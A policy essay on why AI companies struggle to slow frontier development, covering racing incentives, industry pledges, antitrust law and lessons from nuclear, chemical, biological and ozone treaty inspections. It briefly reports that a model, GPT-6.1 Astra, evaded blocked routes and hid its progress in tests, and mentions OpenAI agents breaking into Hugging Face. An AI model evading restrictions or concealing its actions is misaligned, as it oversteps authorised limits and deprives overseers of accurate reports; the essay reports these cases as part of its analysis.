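In the spring of 1946 President Truman postponed the first peacetime atomic test, at Bikini Atoll, from 15 May to 1 July so that members of Congress could attend. In September he called off the last of the three planned explosions. Neither decision did the programme much harm. No other American organisation was building bombs, so none could overtake it, and it had no customers or shareholders to lose. But after the first Soviet test in August 1949, foreign competition alone was enough to make restraint difficult. Two months later the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

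An AI company has foreign competitors too, but it also has several at home that sell much the same thing to the same customers. If it slows down alone, they can take its business.

### What a slower company stands to lose

OpenAI spends much more than it earns, and investors make up the difference. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $10 billion and spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Huxiu reports that Japan's SoftBank put in another $10 billion on 1 October, less than OpenAI's third-quarter loss, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion in bridge financing at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, enough to cover about eight months of losses at that rate.

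That valuation is 28 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and it needs to be, because investors would not pay that multiple for a company they expected to stay the same size.

Anthropic has stronger finances. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. In November it went public in a record share sale, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). People who bought shares with that potential market in mind are unlikely to welcome a long pause.

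AI models also lose value quickly. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A developer that stopped improving its models would have to keep cutting prices to hold its customers. Even talk of slowing down can worry customers, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down.

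The effect of restraint on staff is harder to predict. Employees who hold shares lose money if growth slows, and ambitious researchers may prefer a lab that is moving faster. But some employees leave because they think the work is going too fast. An Anthropic researcher did so in September, warning about the danger to humanity. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

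### Two companies and a foreign rival

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this pressure works. Companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if both slowed.

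If a government fines any company that races, and the fine reduces its payoff by 2, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 − 2 = 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 − 2 = −1 by racing. The same is true for B, so both companies slow and get 3 each. Both should welcome the fine, since it leaves them better off and neither has to pay it.

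If a foreign company that the government can't fine also competes, it takes business worth 2 from each of A and B when both slow. That leaves them with 1 each, the same as when everyone raced, so they no longer gain from the rule. The fine is also too small to enforce the rule, because a company that expects the other to slow can now get 2 by racing and paying the fine, but only 1 by slowing. The government would have to raise the fine above 3 to make both slow, and the companies would have no reason to support the increase.

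How much ground companies lose to a foreign rival by slowing down depends on how far behind the rival is. Amodei accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. With a lead of about three months, American companies could delay only briefly unless China slowed down as well.

The example omits accidents, which could change the result. Suppose that if either or both companies race, there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which each loses 20, an average loss of 2. Without a fine or a foreign rival, a company that races alone then averages 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down. But if B is racing, A averages −1 by racing too and −2 by slowing down. Each company would therefore slow down if it were sure the other would, and race otherwise. Outside evaluators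 who could confirm that both had slowed down might then do as much good as a fine.

Real companies also interact repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, and they can slow down a little without stopping. Most victims of an AI disaster would be outside the two companies, and the table leaves out their losses. So even companies that fully counted their own losses could move faster than the public would want.

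### Slowing down in practice

On 12 September 2026, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). A cheaper version of an existing model need not improve on the best models, so these releases didn't break a promise to slow the frontier, but the two companies were clearly still competing for customers.

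Altman told the UN Security Council the next day that OpenAI did not consider itself trapped in a race. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, and he promised to do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Roytburg points out that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that no company can slow down alone.

OpenAI kept the promise within a week. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved the model just before its developer conference on 29 September. Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems, said Astra had not met the company's standards for staying within its authorised limits and telling users plainly what it had done. In some tests, when the normal way of doing a task was blocked, Astra tended to evade the restriction and hide its progress.

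This was real restraint, but it also made commercial sense. Huxiu cites bank analysts who thought OpenAI had been shrewd, because an agent that deceived corporate customers could have led to lawsuits and a lasting loss of trust. OpenAI also already had a substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as good at programming and computer use and cost a fifth as much. By early December, OpenAI was selling a newer Astra.

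Mark Zuckerberg thinks incentives like these are enough. He wrote in September that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also argued that demand will push companies towards safety.

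Zuckerberg is right about faults that customers notice. But a customer has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists, and can't judge the risks of a system that a company uses only for its own research. Zuckerberg also has an interest in opposing a general slowdown, since Meta's best models trail Anthropic's and a slowdown would make it harder to catch up. So does Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips. He has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

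Anthropic went further than OpenAI or Meta on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company planned to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). It said no particular accident had prompted the decision. Amodei put the usual gap between American frontier companies at only a few months, so six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead.

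Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Anthropic will start by imposing a 14-day wait on itself, according to InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026). Anthropic thinks everyone should wait at least two months but will wait only two weeks if other developers don't have to, and the difference is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the wait it will accept.

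The Chinese company Moonshot also gave up some capability. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The decision is evidence that Chinese developers will sometimes hold capabilities back. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, and in November it put the weights online. Even without the removed material, the model ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in December.

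### The Seoul commitments

Companies have also made promises together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

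By the end of 2025 the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so about two in five of the signatories had not published one. Some of the companies that had were slow to follow their own rules. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the safety details weeks later. Google said it had honoured its commitments.

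Competition also weakened the frameworks' promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, according to Time magazine. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Company A reasons the same way in the example, although Anthropic takes the danger more seriously than most companies do.

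The Seoul commitments had no inspectors and no penalties. California's 2025 law partly filled that gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, which equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### Paying for and against rules

Most of the industry's election money has gone to opponents of strict rules. The political action committee Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million in a year, according to the historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). By comparison, the federal centre that tests frontier models has a budget of $10 million. The committee's backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set aside a further $65 million for state elections, the New York Times reported in February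 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules. These political spending figures predate the last months of the midterm campaign.

Public statements and political spending don't always match. On 30 November Brockman and Altman jointly called for common safety standards and a limit on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Brockman had helped fund a committee that warns AI rules will let China take the lead. He may have changed his mind, or he may want different rules from the ones the committee opposes.

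Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want to burden smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know their call for rules was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A leader has a lot to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, as does a company losing $10.9 billion a quarter if the rule also lets it spend less on data centres.

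The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two sets of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who sold alcohol when the shops were closed. A chief executive can have both motives, believing a rule is right and expecting to profit from it. Looking at what each proposed rule would do and whom it would burden is therefore more useful than asking whether Amodei or Altman is sincere.

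A company that mainly wanted to hurt smaller rivals would favour fixed costs that apply to everyone, such as expensive tests and licences. Anthropic endorsed California's law, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. Amodei's waiting period would also fall hardest on whoever has the best model, which may well be Anthropic. Both facts count against the suspicion that Anthropic supports regulation to hurt smaller rivals. But a licensing requirement that only a few companies could afford to meet would keep out later challengers, and a leading company might accept a delay today to get that requirement.

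A company that restrains itself before a law requires it also gives evidence of its motives, because one that only wanted protection would wait for its rivals. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by postponing its training run. It has also committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). No company has yet given the stronger evidence of continuing to support a rule after falling behind, or of pausing long enough to lose its lead.

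Some companies want rules simply because they dislike surprises. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (June 2026) described an industry that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and was now struggling with his plans to vet new models. Some people in the industry missed Biden's regulations.

### When slowing down together is illegal

American competition law was written to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown by the leading AI companies looks a lot like such an agreement. In the example, A and B each gain 2 by slowing together, but the table can't show whether that gain comes from avoiding disasters or from spending less on research while charging customers the same price for worse products.

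Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay. They claim that the public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The case may well fail, since publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is not the same as making a deal. But company lawyers will take it as a reason to keep their clients from discussing anything more specific.

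AI companies that agree to delay a model for safety reasons may not be able to use safety as a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that forbade members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to share test results would be easier to defend, because companies can share results and still compete.

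Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least make them legal. Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration was hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360 reported blunter criticism in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the administration, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety.

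Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such guidance would be quick and let officials set conditions, though it would not stop customers from suing.

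The Defense Production Act offers another route, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials used it during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. However, a court might doubt that Congress meant the act to cover agreements to produce less. Neither American guidance nor an American exemption would protect the companies from European competition authorities.

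Competition law is a barrier to private agreements, but it would hardly affect a public rule. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not have to agree with one another on anything. The same would be true of a treaty that each government carried out through its own law. The companies need an exemption from competition law mainly because their government won't regulate them.

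### Private rules across borders

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes a middle way between company promises and government regulation. Governments would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to join. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Governments could withdraw authority from a body that became too lax. Ball also wants the bodies to pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

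Ball argues that private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments. A certifier needs only a contract with a developer, while two governments need a treaty and laws to carry it out. A certifier can also hire engineers at market salaries and change its tests without asking a legislature.

Nuclear power provides good evidence that companies can gain by keeping one another safe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body whose engineers inspect members' plants. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a similar worldwide association. Engineers from one country began examining power stations in another, and no parliament had to ratify the arrangement. The operators cooperated because they had learned that an accident at one plant could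 turn voters against all of them.

But these visits, like safeguards inspections, revealed little of military value. An American certifier inspecting Moonshot, or a Chinese one inspecting OpenAI, would see methods that both countries consider vital to their security. Either government could refuse to allow the inspections, so a private body would still need the agreement between states that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

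Ball's reward for joining, protection from lawsuits, also depends on national courts. Protection in American courts is worth a lot to OpenAI but very little to a Chinese developer with no American assets. Other governments would have to offer their own companies something comparable to give them a similar reason to join.

Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Shipping has this problem because shipowners pay private classification societies to inspect their vessels and can switch between them. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The Italian society RINA had certified it as seaworthy, and a French court later convicted RINA for its part in the disaster. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they rely on a government that is willing to punish a certifier in its own country even when foreign competitors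 can use a more lenient one.

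## Inspection, trade secrets and industry support for treaties

International inspectors have visited private companies since the 1970s. Companies in nuclear power, chemicals, biotechnology and refrigerants have each faced a treaty that affected their business. Some helped governments write the rules and others lobbied against them. These four industries show that private companies can cooperate, though they are too few to prove what makes companies do so.

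### Nuclear power and unequal inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had young nuclear industries that hoped to export, and their American and British competitors would face no inspectors. German and Japanese companies feared industrial espionage, and they also expected the interruptions and paperwork to raise their costs but not their competitors'.

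President Lyndon Johnson responded to the complaint about fairness on 2 December 1967. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals*. Once the treaty's safeguards applied, he would let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all American nuclear activities, government and private, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers were meant to put General Electric and Westinghouse under the same burden as Siemens. They did not help prevent the spread of the bomb, since both countries already had it.

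The IAEA explained in 1971 that its older safeguards covered single installations or particular quantities of material, but the new ones had to cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. To address the fear of espionage, engineers at the West German research centre in Karlsruhe proposed that inspectors follow the material and largely ignore the machinery. They would measure it at a few "strategic points", such as where it enters and leaves a plant. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of uranium enter a fuel factory, 990 leave as fuel and 8 leave as waste. The inspectors have to account for the other 2 kilograms, but they don't need to know how the factory makes its fuel.

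The agency's board approved a model agreement on these lines, INFCIRC/153, in 1971, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts. Under this agreement, the agency may ask only for the information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. A government can reject individual inspectors and make them read sensitive design documents on its own premises. It can also have a boundary drawn around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and what comes out. East Germany accepted the same principle of inspection at strategic points in its agreement, published in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972).

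West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The British offer took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. But the agency has little money for inspections in countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons, so it has inspected few of the plants the United States offered. Equal treatment was therefore largely symbolic, though it helped make the treaty acceptable to West Germany and Japan.

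These limits on inspectors also made cheating easier, because people who visit agreed points in declared plants are unlikely to find an undeclared one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the system repeatedly missed secret facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the Iraqi programme, governments drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors look more widely. The protection that West German and Japanese industry had obtained for its secrets was reasonable, but governments corrected the weakness that came with it only after Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons.

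### Chemical companies help write a treaty

American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and then successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use. Their attitude changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange showed them how military work could damage a company's reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the country's chemical production, began supporting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives three reasons: the companies no longer made the weapons, so they had no sales to lose; they preferred helping to write a treaty to having one imposed on them; and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look terrible.

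A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check because ordinary factories can make them. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons. For inspections, it sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are in weapons and in commerce. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals.

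| Category | Example | Plant must declare yearly output above | Plant is open to routine inspection above | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no commercial use | Sarin | 100 grams | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: heavy commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

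A factory that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it and expect inspectors, but it wouldn't have to declare the same amount of phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

For the two lowest categories, inspectors can make at most 20 visits a year to any one country. In 1997 Senator Joseph Biden said about 1,900 American plants were in those categories, which gave each one roughly a 1% chance of a visit each year. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, and more than 90% would only have to fill in a three-page form.

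The chemical industry asked for such wide inspections. Early drafts concentrated on plants that made the most suspicious commercial chemicals, and most of those were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons or their ingredients, wherever it was. More companies would then face inspection, but Western ones would carry a smaller share of the burden. American officials liked the idea at first, but then worked to narrow it because it would have exposed sensitive military sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting military and intelligence secrets was a much bigger problem in the negotiations than protecting trade secrets.

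Governments and companies tried out the inspections before they agreed to them. In February 1992, Australia reported to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on a trial inspection of a plant in the lower categories. Frederick Webber, the American association's president, later said its members had put the procedures through "live-fire tests over and over again".

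### Managed access

The treaty also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. Diplomats made this tolerable through managed access, which lets the inspected side protect secrets unrelated to compliance, within agreed limits. Its staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. They can also restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If they deny access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

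Before some routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government and the inspectors' organisation negotiate a facility agreement that sets out where the inspectors may go and what they may see. The treaty also has an annex on confidentiality, and governments can screen the list of inspectors in advance. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his officials would ask each company what it wanted to hide and draft the agreement around that (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

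Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same committee that this would not be enough. In a mock inspection of a plant that made rocket propellant, a team had taken samples outside the building. Analysis of the samples revealed the propellant's ingredients and much about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. Covering machines or locking doors would not have protected this information. Reinsch replied that American escorts had procedures for limiting the instruments' output to relevant information. Inspectors can run the usual instrument in a mode that compares a sample with a library of banned chemicals and hides everything else. Bailey objected that an inspector could still take a sample secretly, perhaps with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. Companies that judged the risk for themselves still supported the treaty.

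Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, feared that a visitor could copy its processes by seeing how it arranged its equipment and what temperatures it used. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, pointed out that the association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty might affect as many as 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld's argument that big companies can cope with regulation, and that regulation keeps smaller competitors out. A similar complaint is now common about AI rules.

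Many supporters also had a commercial reason, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that don't join. Webber warned in a letter that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States stayed out (quoted on the Federation of American Scientists page *Business backs the CWC*). The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

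Congress then took until October 1998 to pass the law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. European countries received close to 60% of the industry inspections in 1998, and their governments protested, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The American law also weakened a working inspection system that industry had helped to design, by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country.

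### Drug companies and germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995, after revelations about Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons, its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. Under the drafts, companies and laboratories with relevant equipment would file declarations. International staff would routinely visit some of these sites and could investigate a suspected violation if a member asked.

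PhRMA, the association of large American drug companies, was willing to accept declarations and investigations but opposed the routine visits. It feared that the visits would expose trade secrets and harm its members' reputations, as it explained in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*. Seachrist reported that biotechnology companies objected most to "clarification visits", which would follow when another country had a question about a declaration. A visited company might get the same bad press as a suspected weapon maker, and a knowledgeable inspector might learn something valuable.

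PhRMA and the biotechnology industry's association both supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so these companies weren't against arms control in general. But their secrets were easier to steal than those of a chemical plant. A microbe that a company has spent years improving can reproduce, so a thief may need only a few cells. At the time, a new drug took 10 to 12 years and about $360 million to develop. The industry had also had a bad experience in 1994, when the State Department mishandled a visit it had arranged for Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

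On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. In his speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he mentioned the danger to business secrets several times, but his main argument was that the inspectors' visits wouldn't catch anyone. Chemical weapons need particular ingredients, and only a limited number of recognisable plants make them, so an undeclared plant would be suspicious. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could produce germs for a weapon. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the total kept changing. The protocol would have sent inspectors to a nearly random selection of them.

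Drug companies probably contributed to this weakness. They had pressed for limits on visits, which made it easier for officials to say that the protocol would not work. But Mahley said the government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information. If so, more cooperation from the companies could not have saved the protocol.

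The government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks after his speech, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. Officials described both projects as defensive, but inspectors would have asked difficult questions about them.

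Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had kept negotiating. Russia, which many governments suspected of still running a germ weapons programme, wanted the protocol to set quantities of germs that a country could hold without raising suspicion. It also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Developing countries wanted binding promises of aid, and a group led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the informal club of countries that restricts exports of dangerous biological equipment. All decisions required consensus, so any of these disputes could have blocked an agreement. Ward strongly favours the Western position and is quick to distrust the other side's motives, but the demands were in the negotiating text.

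Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the American announcement ended the talks that summer. Drug companies were one cause among several, and probably not the decisive one. They mattered most by not supporting the protocol. A powerful chemical industry had told a sceptical Senate that it could live with the chemical treaty's inspections, but no industry did the same for the germ protocol. Later, when there were no longer any negotiations to join, Sullivan and Gorka urged drug companies to copy the chemical industry's managed access, and industry experts tried to reconcile inspections with trade secrets in a report for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

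### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous. It looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because they would cost more and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal.

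In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. It said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also expected the US government to restrict CFCs eventually, and wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, only around 2% of its sales, and it was in a better position than most of its competitors to sell substitutes.

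In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to freeze production of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The following March, after a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

The Montreal Protocol protected companies that complied by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to stop importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country therefore couldn't profit by staying out and selling cheap CFCs to members. South Korea, which exported appliances, joined in 1992. China and India joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch away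 from CFCs. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol didn't need foreign inspectors in DuPont's factories because governments report how much of the controlled chemicals their companies make and trade, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. These measurements revealed illegal production without exposing trade secrets, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace.

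### Developers, cloud providers and chip makers

Five American companies made all the country's CFCs, while Mahley's biological sites may have numbered in the tens of thousands. AI looks promising because it too is concentrated in a few companies. Perhaps a dozen train frontier models, and a few large cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, own or rent out much of the computing power. Chip making is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. An agreement limited to the largest training runs could therefore cover nearly all the relevant companies. Supervising everyone who modifies an open-weight model would be as hard as supervising Mahley's biological sites, because thousands of companies and individuals do that and no one has a list of them.

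Companies also care about what a treaty would stop them from selling. Chemical companies had already left the weapons business, and DuPont had a replacement product to sell. A limit on large training runs would restrict an AI developer's main product, and older models are a poor substitute because they lose value quickly. A ban on particular abilities would cost developers less. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of one of its Kimi models and still had a product that people wanted. If a treaty limited training, cloud providers could rent their chips to other customers, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also lose money as investors in AI developers. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a strict limit, but it might do well from a rule that required new chips able to record their own use, because it would then, like DuPont, have a replacement to sell to customers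 who had to buy one.

However, avoiding these costs won't make a company rich if it ruins the company's reputation. DuPont and other chemical companies sold to a public that associated their products with harm. OpenAI has had similar publicity since its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a company in that position may welcome an outside inspection that clears it. Nvidia and TSMC are under less pressure, since few people blame them for what a chatbot does. But concern for their reputations also made drug companies resist inspections, because a visit prompted by a question could look like an accusation. Random visits to every large developer would avoid this problem, just as nobody suspects a chemical plant of making nerve gas because it was randomly selected for inspection.

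In the three industries that accepted controls, companies or their governments insisted that competitors carry a similar burden. For AI, this means above all that American and Chinese companies have to face the same rules. Johnson's offer suggests that the United States could usefully start by opening some of its own commercial data centres to inspection before asking others to do so. But this would not be enough, because Johnson was reassuring allies, while a president negotiating over AI would be dealing with a rival. Cloud providers would also want the rules to cover their competitors in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, because customers could otherwise move there to avoid inspections. Nvidia would resist a requirement to put recording devices in its chips unless Huawei had to do the same.

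The factor least favorable to inspecting AI is the value of the secrets an inspection might expose. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An inspector could also memorize some of a developer's best training methods. In this respect, a frontier developer resembles a drug company with a valuable microbe. Developers of open-weight models have less to lose because they publish the weights, but most keep their data and some of their methods secret.

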